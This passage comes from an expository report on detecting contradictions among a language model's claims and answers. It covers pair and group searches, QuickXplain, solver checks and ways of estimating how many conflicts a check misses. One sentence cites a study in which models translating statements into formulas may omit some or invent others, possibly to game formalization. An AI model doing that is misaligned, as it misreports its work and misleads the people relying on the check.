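Comparing every claim with every other one finds direct disagreements like these. The difficulty is the number of pairs. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, worked with a local government's personnel policies, which contained 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. They reduced these in three steps:

1. For each clause, a search found the 25 most promising partners. A model had written a sentence that would contradict the clause, and the search favoured clauses similar to that sentence. This left about 31,000 pairs.
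2. A small, cheap model discarded the pairs that were clearly compatible, which left 490.
3. A stronger model judged each remaining pair separately.

The policies contained 100 conflicts planted as a test. Given only the two clauses in a pair, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 of the planted conflicts and reported 29 false ones. Given the five clauses before and after each as well, it confirmed 76 and reported 5 false ones. A policy often states a rule in one clause and the exception in the next, so a pair can look contradictory without the surrounding text.

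The same method found five real conflicts in public documents. In one, two University of South Florida policies require different forms for the same discrimination report.

### Why pairs are not enough

As the train example showed, a conflict may not show up in any pair. A more regular example is easier to extend to larger conflicts. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe each work one shift, either early or late, and a model affirms three claims:

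1. Anna and Ben work different shifts.
2. Ben and Chloe work different shifts.
3. Anna and Chloe work different shifts.

Any two of these claims can both be true. They have one person in common, who could work early while the other two work late. But the three claims cannot all be true. If Anna works early, then Ben works late by claim 1, and Chloe works early by claim 2. Anna and Chloe then work the same shift, which contradicts claim 3. The same contradiction follows if Anna works late.

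He and colleagues prove a general version, which is a graph-colouring problem. There are N people and N − 1 shifts, and for every two people there is a claim that they work different shifts, which makes N(N − 1)/2 claims. Any two of these claims are compatible, but together they require N shifts, one more than there are.

The same construction shows that no fixed group size is enough. If we drop any one claim, the two people it mentions can share a shift and everyone else can have their own, so the remaining claims are consistent. With five people and four shifts, all ten claims are needed to produce the conflict, so checking every group of nine would miss it.

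Conflicts among three statements also occur in ordinary text. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, use the example of a family that always holidays in the tropics in winter, enjoys skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year, in winter. (Even this conflict depends on an unstated assumption, since the family might live near a ski slope.)

They generated such sets with a model and hid them among other documents. The models they tested, from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, found conflicts between two documents more easily than conflicts among three. The quality of the three-document examples may partly explain this difference. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such examples, compared with 84 of 100 simpler cases, and one published example contains two identical descriptions of an artist and no evident conflict.

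### Larger groups

Testing every group of three statements finds the conflict over the shifts, but a list of 60 statements has 34,220 such groups. It takes fewer tests to divide the list into parts and test each part as a whole, as VeriSpec did with its topics.

He and colleagues explain that when an inconsistent list is divided in two, the first half may be inconsistent, the second half may be inconsistent, or both halves may be consistent because the conflict needs statements from each. In the last case, testing the halves separately won't reveal the conflict, however good the judge is. A random division into halves splits a two-statement conflict about half the time and a three-statement conflict about three-quarters of the time.

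Overlapping groups avoid this problem for conflicts among up to a chosen number of statements. For conflicts among three, the checker can divide the 60 statements into six blocks of ten and test every combination of three blocks. Any three statements lie in at most three blocks, so at least one test includes all of them. This takes 20 tests of 30 statements each and covers all 34,220 groups of three. With twelve blocks of five, the checker needs 220 tests, but each involves only 15 statements. The best block size depends on how many statements the judge can handle reliably at once.

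### When every claim matters

Another example from He and colleagues shows that a conflict can involve an entire list of claims. In one version, 30 lamps stand in a circle, each on or off. The list has one claim for each lamp, about whether the next lamp is in the same state or the opposite one.

To test the claims, start at one lamp and go round the circle. Each "opposite" switches the state and each "same" keeps it. On returning to the first lamp, we must find it in the state we started with, so the number of "opposite" claims has to be even. In symbols, let zᵢ be the state of lamp i (0 or 1), and let xᵢ be 1 if the claim about the next lamp is "opposite" and 0 if it is "same". The claims are

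zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ,

where ⊕ means adding and keeping only whether the result is odd or even. Since the last claim leads back to the first lamp, the claims are consistent exactly when

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₃₀ = 0.

Changing any one of the 30 claims from "same" to "opposite" changes whether the list is consistent. Any 29 of the claims are consistent on their own, and reading only 29 gives no information about whether all 30 are consistent.

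A judge that counts the "opposite" claims will get this right immediately, but one that forms an overall impression of the list probably won't. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that the type of network behind language models has difficulty with such functions. Most real conflicts are surely smaller than this, but the example rules out any general method that checks only parts of a list and combines the verdicts.

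### Finding the conflict with QuickXplain

Testing the whole list avoids all these gaps and takes only one call to the judge. But the judge returns only "consistent" or "inconsistent", so the checker still has to find the statements responsible for an inconsistency. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm (2004) does this by dividing the list, and it can still find conflicts between statements in different parts. It leaves out some of the statements and tests the rest. If the rest is still inconsistent, the omitted statements aren't needed to explain the conflict. If the rest is consistent, at least one omitted statement is needed, and the algorithm searches among them while keeping the others in the test as background.

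Take eight statements about a meeting:

1. The meeting is about the budget.
2. The meeting is on Friday.
3. The meeting starts at 15:00.
4. The meeting lasts two hours.
5. Dana attends the whole meeting.
6. Six people are invited.
7. The meeting is over by 16:00.
8. Dana can stay for only one hour.

There are two minimal conflicts, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. The search below has the same steps as an abstract example in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020), which also proves that the algorithm works.

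| Test | Statements tested | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Consistent | Something from 5 to 8 is needed |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | Consistent | 7 or 8 is needed |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | Inconsistent | 7 is needed, 8 is not |
| 5 | 1 to 4, and 7 | Inconsistent | 5 and 6 are not needed |
| 6 | 7 | Consistent | Something from 1 to 4 is needed |
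| 7 | 1, 2, 7 | Consistent | 3 or 4 is needed |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Consistent | 4 is needed |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Consistent | 3 is needed |
| 10 | 3, 4, 7 | Inconsistent | 1 and 2 are not needed |

The algorithm finds {3, 4, 7} in ten tests, whereas testing every pair and every group of three would take 84. Each run finds only one conflict, and this run misses {4, 5, 8} because it discarded statement 8 in the fourth test.

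With a perfect judge, the number of tests needed to find a conflict of size k among N statements grows at most in proportion to k log N. For three statements among 1,000, k log₂ N is about 30. The actual number of tests may be a small multiple of that, but it is far smaller than the 166 million possible groups of three. No method that tests only whether a set is consistent could do much better. Each test has two possible results, so q tests can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, and telling 166 million groups apart takes at least 28 tests.

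QuickXplain needs fewer tests than a search through groups of three, but its tests are harder, and some involve almost the whole list. A wrong reply early on can send the search in the wrong direction. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten replies in the meeting example are right is only about 60%. The checker can confirm the result with four more tests, by testing {3, 4, 7} again and then each of its three pairs. These tests involve very few statements, so the judge should be at its most reliable.

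QuickXplain also assumes that adding a statement never makes an inconsistent set consistent. A judge that reads ordinary language may break this rule, since a further belief can remove an apparent conflict, as the time zone did in the train example. The search could then report a conflict that another statement on the list resolves. The false alarms that Sami and colleagues removed by adding context had a similar cause, so any reported conflict is worth showing to the judge again with the related beliefs included.

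A checker that cares about one answer can keep it in every test as background. Suppose the answer is "Dana attends the whole meeting". The search might find that statements 4 and 8 conflict with it. But it might instead find a conflict among statements 3, 4 and 7 that has nothing to do with Dana. The checker can distinguish these cases by testing the statements again without the answer. If they still conflict, the checker should remove one of them and search again. It may have to try removing each in turn, because removing statement 4 would also remove the conflict about Dana.

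### Repairing the list

He and colleagues use QuickXplain in a program called QXR, which repairs an inconsistent list while keeping as much of it as possible. It works in rounds:

1. Ask a language model whether the list is consistent, and stop if it is.
2. If not, use QuickXplain to find a minimal conflict.
3. Delete at least one statement from each conflict found in this round.
4. Return to step 1 with the shorter list.

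A set of statements that includes at least one member of every conflict is called a hitting set. Deleting a hitting set makes the list consistent, so the best repair deletes the smallest one. In the meeting example, the smallest hitting set is {4}, because statement 4 belongs to both conflicts. Finding the smallest hitting set can take a very long time, so QXR uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the statement in the most unresolved conflicts. With m conflicts, this rule deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many statements as necessary, which is about 3.3 times as many for ten conflicts.

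The greedy rule only helps when the program has found several conflicts at once. QXR can divide a list into groups and find a conflict in each, but in the main experiments it treated the whole list as one group, so it found one conflict per round and had no basis for choosing which statement in it to delete. In the meeting example, it might delete statement 3 in the first round. It would then find {4, 5, 8} and have to delete another statement, although deleting statement 4 alone would have been enough.

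QXR also treats all statements as equally worth keeping, whereas the solver in REFLEX weights each one by the model's confidence in it. He and colleagues suggest adding such weights, and warn that deleting claims to restore consistency can suppress a correct minority view.

### Does it beat a single judgment?

He and colleagues compared QXR with a single prompt that gives a model all the claims and asks for the largest consistent selection. They built lists of claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC list had 24 to 32 claims, with two to six planted contradictions among them. The FEVER lists had 20 to 62 claims, some of which belonged to more than one conflict.

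The main measure is recall, the share of valid claims that a method keeps:

| Model | VitaminC, single judgment | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, single judgment | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.780 | 0.990 |

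An average VitaminC list has about 24 valid claims. Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 14 of them with a single judgment and about 23 with QXR. On FEVER, the same model did slightly better without QXR, and its precision (the share of kept claims that are valid) was also higher, at 0.995 against 0.971 with QXR.

With the single judgment, most models removed the contradictions but also many consistent claims. Claude Opus 4.6's poor result on VitaminC probably had an additional cause, because its precision was only 0.654, while every other model reached at least 0.955. The prompt required the model to copy every claim it kept, so some of its replies may have been in the wrong format. QXR needs only a one-word reply to each question, which may explain part of its advantage.

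A program can get high recall by deleting nothing. On VitaminC, keeping every claim would give a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.86, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of about 0.92. With a single judgment, six of the seven models scored below that, so their repairs were worse than leaving the list alone. With QXR, all seven scored between 0.96 and 0.98, which is a smaller improvement than the recall figures suggest.

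In a more realistic test with conflicting search results, QXR raised Qwen2.5 32B's F1 score from 0.845 to 0.920 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.882 to 0.870.

Every planted conflict in VitaminC was a pair. A perfect judge could have found them all by comparing the 378 pairs in a list of 28 claims, so VitaminC does not measure whether QXR finds conflicts among three or more claims. That claim is supported by the proof, which assumes a perfect judge. The VitaminC results do show that QXR finds pairs with far fewer tests than comparing every pair would take. Four conflicts of size two among 28 claims need about 4 × 2 × log₂ 28 ≈ 38 tests, or a small multiple of that.

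### Contradictions across related questions

So far the statements have come from a ready-made list. In practice, people often ask a model several questions about the same situation, and its answers can contradict each other. The April 2026 paper *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* presents a benchmark for this, with 390 case files and 2,450 bundles of about five related questions. Each case file is a set of facts and rules about a matter such as scheduling, access rights or a diagnosis. For each question, the model has to decide whether the case file proves a statement, refutes it or leaves it open.

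In one case, a model answers that two meetings can overlap. It later answers that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity, although these two together would. Each answer may seem reasonable alone, but under the rules of the case file they cannot both be true.

To build the solver-checked record described earlier, the program translates each answer into a logical formula and adds it to the case file. If there is a contradiction, the solver identifies a set of answers that conflict, and the model revises one or more of them. After two failed attempts, the program changes the latest answer to "unknown". For DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

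| Method | Correct answers | Bundles without contradiction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts gave the most correct answers but still left a contradiction in more than a third of the bundles, because each vote concerned only one question. The solver took about half as long and removed most of the contradictions. The four other models in the full comparison showed the same pattern. For the weakest, Mixtral-8x22B, the share of bundles without a contradiction rose from 46% to 88%.

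The program keeps revising answers until the solver accepts them, so part of the rise to 94% follows from the procedure itself. A model could also avoid contradicting itself by always answering "unknown", which asserts nothing, but the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so this does not explain the rise.

Accuracy is the more independent measure, and it rose by only five points. After the repair, 15% of the answers were still wrong. If all bundles had the same number of questions, at least 15% of them would contain an error. Only 6% had a contradiction, so at least 9% were consistent but contained an error. The real figure is probably much higher, because this calculation assumes that the errors are concentrated in as few bundles as possible.

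### A model or a solver as the judge

Of the two main experiments, the one by He and colleagues asked a language model whether claims in ordinary language were compatible, while the cross-question benchmark used a formal solver. When a solver finishes, its answer is correct for the formulas it received, whether there are ten or several thousand, but the translation from text to formulas is the weak point.

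*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) lists some typical translation errors. A translation may reverse a comparison or an "if-then" rule, leave out a requirement, or attach a condition to the wrong thing, and the solver will still run without an error message. For example, if a model translates "The meeting is over by 16:00" as "The end is at 16:00 or later", the solver will correctly find that the formulas for the meeting's start, length and end are consistent, even though the original statements conflict. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) adds that when models translate several statements together, they may omit some or invent new ones.

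Inconsistent naming is particularly bad for a consistency check. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translation that uses "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated terms. Splitting a term this way removes a link between statements, so it can hide a conflict but not create one. The usual result is that the check wrongly reports the statements as consistent.

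Small error rates add up here too. In the cross-question benchmark, annotators judged about 93% of a sample of translated answers to be correct. If errors are independent, all the statements in a three-statement conflict are correct about 80% of the time, but all those in a ten-statement conflict only 48%.

A language model avoids the translation and can use everything the wording suggests, but it becomes less reliable as the number of statements grows and they depend more on one another. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on logical formulas with many short conditions. Most of the models tended to call every formula consistent, which can produce a high score when most of the formulas are consistent. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each inconsistent formula with a nearly identical consistent one and counted a pair only if the model got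 both right. Under this scoring, a model that always replies "consistent" gets zero, even though it is right about half of the individual formulas.

GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right when the formulas had 25 variables, which in this test meant roughly 90 to 100 conditions. With 50 variables it got 35% right, and only about a fifth of the runs finished. It still did well with 50 variables on an easier type of formula, where each condition connects only two variables. These formulas are much harder than a list of ordinary beliefs. Current models are stronger than GPT-5, so their accuracy probably starts to fall at larger sizes, but a small solver program handled all of these formulas.

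The bias towards "consistent" also depends on the question. When Sami and colleagues gave two older models a whole policy document and asked them to find all its contradictions, the models found more than 90% of the planted ones, but fewer than 14% of their reports were correct. A request to list contradictions suggests that there are some. It is safer to ask a neutral question about consistency, and to include some sets the checker knows are consistent and others it knows are inconsistent, to measure how often the judge errs in each direction.

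Asking several models helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and the most accurate models shared even more of their errors.

A solver and a model have different weaknesses, so comparing them is more informative than adding another model. If the model reports a conflict among three statements and the solver does not, the checker can read just those three translations. Either one of them contains an error, or the model relied on an unstated assumption. If only the solver reports a conflict, the model may have missed it, or the translation may have added a premise or omitted an exception.

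### Which tests to run, and in what order

For a list of 30 statements, the tests compare as follows:

| Test | Calls to the judge | What it can miss, even with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim against a source | 30 | Conflicts between claims whose sources disagree |
| The whole list | 1 | Nothing on the list |
| Every three of six blocks | 20 | Some conflicts among four or more statements |
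| Every pair | 435 | All minimal conflicts among three or more |
| Every group of three | 4,060 | All minimal conflicts among four or more |

The checker should first compare claims with a reliable source wherever one exists, because this can show which statement is false and a consistency check cannot. After that, the whole-list test is almost always worth running, since it takes only one call. If it reports a conflict, QuickXplain can find a conflicting set of statements in a few dozen calls, and the checker should then retest that set on its own and in context.

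If the whole-list test finds nothing, the judge may have missed a conflict. The 20 block tests check every pair and every group of three again, with only 15 statements at a time. They are worth running when missing a conflict would be clearly worse than making 20 more calls. Testing all 435 pairs makes sense only if the judge is unreliable even with 15 statements. A collection of hundreds or thousands of statements may be too much for a model to test at once. In that case, the checker can start with likely pairs, as Sami and colleagues did, and then test larger groups around the answer.

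Translating statements for a solver is worthwhile when they are mainly about times, quantities, permissions or strict rules, and when the same rules will apply to many answers. Someone can then check the translated rules once and reuse them, so only the new answers need translating. For a single, loosely worded question, most of the work would be writing down assumptions that a model already applies without being given them.

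## Estimating how many conflicts a check missed

When a check finds no conflict between an answer and a set of the model's beliefs, the result is more reassuring if the check was likely to catch a conflict. Suppose 30% of similar answers conflict with something else the model believes, and the check never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a conflict from 30% to about 4% if the check catches 90% of conflicts, but only to about 28% if it catches 10%.

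The result itself does not reveal this share, the check's conflict coverage, so the checker has to estimate it separately.

### A shallow check can score higher

Many studies report a consistency score rather than an estimate of missed conflicts. REFLEX's score, for example, is the share of examined rules that the model's beliefs satisfy, so a conflict outside the belief graph can't lower it.

Suppose 40 conflicts exist around an answer, and each violated rule reveals a different one:

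| Check | Rules examined | Violations | Consistency score | Conflict coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20 | 1 | 95% | 2.5% |
| Deep | 200 | 30 | 85% | 75% |

The shallow check has the better score because it covered fewer rules. Two consistency scores are comparable only if both checks covered the same rules.

Precision doesn't measure coverage either. Reviewers could judge which of VeriSpec's reported conflicts were real, but nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains.

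### Coverage falls as conflicts get larger

A check can find a conflict only if it includes all the statements involved. Suppose it draws 15 of 30 beliefs at random. The 30 beliefs form 435 pairs and the 15 form 105, so a given pair has a 105/435 chance of being in the selection, or 24%. For a given triple the chance is 455/4,060, or 11%. In general, when a check draws m of n beliefs, the chance that it includes a whole conflict of size k is

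C(m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of groups of k that n beliefs form.

A good filter does better than a random draw. If it keeps each relevant belief with independent probability r, it keeps the whole conflict with probability r^k:

| Statements in the conflict | Random half of 30 beliefs | Filter with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 11% | 73% |
| 5 | 2% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 35% |

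To keep 90% of the five-statement conflicts, the filter would need an r of about 0.98. If the check always includes the answer, k counts only the other statements, so k is 2 for the conflict over the 14:00 train. A filter that keeps related beliefs together can keep a larger share of conflicts than r^k, because it tends to keep or drop a conflict's statements together.

A check can miss a conflict because the model doesn't state the beliefs involved, the filter drops them, or the judge doesn't recognise the conflict. If the model states the beliefs 80% of the time, the filter keeps them 81% of the time and the judge recognises the conflict 90% of the time, coverage is about 58%.

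### Planting known conflicts

The most direct way to estimate coverage is to add conflicts on purpose and count how many the check finds. If it finds 28 of 40, estimated coverage is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. With 280 of 400, the interval narrows to 65% to 74%.

If a check that catches 70% of real conflicts found seven, about ten probably exist and it missed three. If it found none, dividing by the coverage always gives zero, but the checker can still estimate how many conflicts the check could have missed. Assuming the check finds or misses each conflict independently, it would miss all of three conflicts only 2.7% of the time at 70% coverage. At 10% coverage, it would miss all of 28 conflicts about 5% of the time.

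A check that reports a conflict but names the wrong statements hasn't found the planted conflict. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates noticing that a document is inconsistent from identifying all the sentences responsible. If a model notices 80% of the inconsistent documents and identifies all the right sentences in 75% of those, it has found the full inconsistency in only 60% of all the inconsistent documents.

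The model also shouldn't be told how many conflicts to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), when GPT-5.4 was told the true number of errors, its score based on how many errors it reported rose from 0.582 to 0.988. Its score based on which errors it reported barely changed, from 0.201 to 0.202.

Planting conflicts also shows which stage of a check misses them. Of the 100 conflicts that Sami and colleagues planted in personnel policies, GPT-5.1 missed 24 when it was also given the surrounding clauses. The filtering stage missed eight of these, and the final judge rejected the other 16, mostly because it classified the two clauses as covering different situations. A better filter could therefore have prevented at most a third of the misses.

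The models tested as judges found 82–94% of the conflicts within a single policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. The planted conflicts were split about evenly between the two kinds. If nine in ten real conflicts were between policies, which is plausible when different people revise them, the share found would be closer to 60% than to GPT-5.1's 76%.

The search method can matter as much as the model. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models collections of 700 memos, 15 of which contradicted what other memos jointly implied. For example, one memo might name a course's teacher, another might give that teacher's hours, and a third might put the course's teacher somewhere else at a different time. GPT-5.6 Sol identified exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of the collections when it read them directly. This fell to 6% when it searched by similarity of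 meaning, because the search returned related memos but not all those needed to connect the facts. When it collected the facts in a table and wrote a program to combine them, it identified the right memos in every collection, at about half the cost of direct reading.

Requiring the exact set of memos is a strict measure. If the model found each memo independently and reported no false ones, a 44% success rate would correspond to finding about 95% of the individual memos, and a 6% rate to finding about 83%. The memos are also unusually easy to put in a table, whereas a model's beliefs about an ordinary question often depend on assumptions that nobody would think to include as columns.

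An easier way to find more conflicts in a long document is to delete the sentences the model has already flagged and ask again, until it finds nothing more. Tan and colleagues found that this generally identified inconsistent sentences better when they added a final filtering step. But conflicts may remain when the model stops finding them, so this method still needs a separate estimate of how many were missed.

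### Do planted conflicts resemble real ones?

An estimate from planted conflicts is valid only if the real ones are about as hard to find, and researchers rarely know whether they are. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. They could not calculate what share of the real contradictions their own method found, because the total was unknown.

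Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same system on both kinds of conflict. When someone uploads a document, the system retrieves similar passages from other documents and uses GPT-4o mini to check whether they conflict. To create the planted conflicts, they replaced an answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a different name, and changed nothing else. The similarity filter missed only one of 211 conflicting passages, and GPT-4o mini detected 78.7% of the conflicting pairs that reached it.

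The real conflicts were 190 contradictions between Wikipedia passages. Only 84.2% of these pairs were similar enough to pass the filter, and the judge recognised 67.4% of all the pairs. The two stages together would have caught 59.5%. The filter did nearly perfectly on the planted conflicts because two passages that differ in one name are almost identical, whereas independent writers use different words. Even 59.5% may be too high, because the real contradictions came from a collection based on ones that Wikipedia editors had already noticed and tagged.

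The gap can be much larger. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in AI research papers and mapped how far each was from the paper's main claims. The best reviewing system detected over 70% of the contradictions in the main claims, and fewer of those further away. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, the same system raised a concern similar to the one in the withdrawal notice in only 26% of cases. Part of this gap also arose because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and because some notices were too vague to match reliably.

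The pattern is similar for errors other than contradictions. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on answers that a model had produced by querying a database. The checks that used a model as judge withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but the overall score withheld only 43.7% of the answers the model actually got wrong. The 70–90% figure also overstates how well the checks recognize errors, because the system withheld about a third or more of the unchanged correct answers, so a test with planted errors needs to include unchanged answers too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) likewise reports a substantial gap between GPT-5.4's results on synthetic errors and on published corrections.

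To test whether planted errors resemble real ones, researchers can mix the two and ask people to tell them apart. In *CLFEC* (2026), a study of errors in professional Chinese writing, two annotators each judged 71.5% of the constructed errors natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of the real ones. But a planted error can look natural and still be easier to find than a real one.

Difficulty also depends on which planted errors the researchers keep. *FLAWS* (2025) removed the easy ones before testing models on scientific papers, keeping 632 of more than 9,000 errors generated with GPT-5. Filtering this way makes sense for comparing models, but the share a model finds of the hardest 7% doesn't estimate the share it would find of all the generated errors, let alone of real ones.

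Real conflicts collected from earlier checks are a better test than planted ones, even if there are only a few dozen, but they leave out the kinds that every earlier check missed. Without real examples, I'd treat the share of planted conflicts that a check finds as an optimistic estimate of the share of real ones it finds.

### Comparing what two filters find

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of conflicts, and it doesn't require deliberately adding any.

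Suppose one filter leads to 12 confirmed conflicts and another to 10, with 6 in common. The second filter found 6 of the first filter's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all conflicts. Since it found 10, about 20 should exist:

N = (first × second) / common = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two filters together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20 conflicts, so about 4 remain unseen and the filters' combined coverage is about 80%. The Chapman formula, a standard correction for small numbers, gives a total of (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4. This estimate is quite uncertain, and its 95% range extends to about 25 conflicts. If the filters have no conflicts in common, the first formula divides by zero and the Chapman estimate is very unreliable.

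The estimate is too low if both filters tend to miss the same kinds of conflict. Suppose another 10 conflicts depend on unstated assumptions, like the one about the time zone, and neither filter can find them. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. Filters that use the same model to judge conflicts are especially likely to miss the same ones.

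The estimate is too high if the filters tend to find different kinds of conflict. If one mostly finds conflicts with shared words and the other mostly finds paraphrases, they will have few in common even if together they find nearly everything. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) mention such a case from their earlier work on mathematics textbooks. They had searched for citations by label and by name, but the overlap was small because authors usually cite a result in only one of these ways.

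False alarms also inflate the estimate. In the example, if 4 of the first filter's 12 conflicts were false alarms that the second filter did not report, the correct estimate would be (8 × 10) / 6, or about 13. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on part of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where compiled files reliably record which statements use which others. They compared that record with a simple text search. Of the uses the search reported, 81.8% were real, and the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number. With a better search, 87.4% were real and the estimate was 1.14 times the true number.

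These ratios are 1/0.818 and 1/0.874. When one of the two lists is complete and correct, the error in the estimate depends only on the other list's precision, even if that list finds as little as the simple search did (16.1% of the uses). A checker should therefore confirm every reported conflict before counting it.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to the survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. One purpose is to decide whether to inspect again, and *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) examined whether the method works with only two people. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used real faults in students' requirements documents, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for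 deciding whether another was necessary. I think the estimates should also be used in consistency checks to decide whether to keep looking. If two filters find few of the same conflicts, it is worth looking for more, though nobody should rely on the exact number.

### Deepening a random sample of checks

Someone who checks many answers can examine a few of them much more thoroughly. Suppose a service checks 500 answers by asking for three reasons per statement to a depth of two, which produces 13 statements per answer. It then picks 50 of these at random and expands them to a depth of five, which produces 364 statements per answer. The ordinary check had found conflicts in 4 of the 50, and the deeper check finds conflicts in those 4 and in 6 others.

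The ordinary check therefore caught 4 of the 10 answers with a known conflict, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%. The sample also suggests that the ordinary check missed a conflict in about 60 of the 500 answers (12%), with a range of roughly 30 to 120.

The sample has to be random. If the service ran deeper checks only on answers that seemed suspicious, it wouldn't learn how many conflicts it had missed in the answers that seemed fine.

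Thorough checks take much more work than ordinary ones. The 50 deep checks produce 18,200 statements, compared with 6,500 for all 500 ordinary checks. Human searches take even longer. *ABCD-LINK* (2025), which covers links between related sentences in different documents, picked sentences at random and searched the other document exhaustively for matches. One of its researchers needed about 11 hours to label 102 links between scientific papers and their reviews, and about 5 hours to label 80 links between news articles.

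The main weakness is that the deeper check also misses conflicts, so the 40% is probably too high. It helps if the deeper check also uses a different method, for example by asking for reasons against the answer and using another filter.

### Auditing the rejected beliefs

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over all relevant documents. Software selects those likely to be relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents it missed, reviewers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it didn't select.

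*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers read a sample of 1,078 discarded documents and find 3 relevant ones. With 95% confidence, between 0.06% and 0.81% of all the discarded documents are relevant, so the search missed 60 to 810 relevant documents and found between 83% and 99% of them.

A checker can audit a filter in the same way, by returning rejected beliefs to the check and seeing whether a conflict appears. Suppose the filter rejected 1,000 beliefs. The checker adds back a random sample of 200, one at a time, and 2 of them produce a conflict. The estimate is then that about 10 of the 1,000 would produce a conflict, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 36.

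Unlike a document, which is relevant or irrelevant by itself, a belief conflicts only in combination with others. If the filter rejected two members of the same conflict, returning only one of them to the check won't expose it. Suppose a conflict consists of the answer and two other beliefs, and the filter keeps each belief independently with a probability of 50%. It loses exactly one of them half the time and both a quarter of the time, so returning single beliefs can expose only two thirds of the missed conflicts. If the conflict involves four beliefs besides the answer, the share drops to 4 in 15. Returning rejected beliefs in groups helps, but makes each test larger.

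Random audits are also weak when conflicts are rare. VeriSpec left at least 20,469 pairs of rules with the same level of authority uncompared. If five of those pairs conflict, someone would have to read about 9,200 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an audit of 300 pairs found no conflicts, there could still be about 200 among all the uncompared pairs.

A filter audit also does not reveal the judge's mistakes. In Sami and colleagues' test, it could have found only the 8 conflicts the filter lost, not the 16 the judge rejected. Legal document searches have the same problem. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing only the discarded documents can make a search seem more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant. For a consistency check, this means re-examining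 some of the sets the judge labeled consistent and some it labeled inconsistent.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how many facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. Their method combines a random sample, an AI search and human verification:

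1. They took a fixed copy of Wikipedia from November 1, 2024.
2. They drew 700 short, self-contained facts uniformly at random from its articles.
3. For each fact, an AI system called CLAIRE searched the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions. It alternated between searching and assessing what it had found, and looked up background when names or technical terms were unclear.
4. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts as potentially inconsistent.
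5. People examined the flagged facts and confirmed 23 of them.

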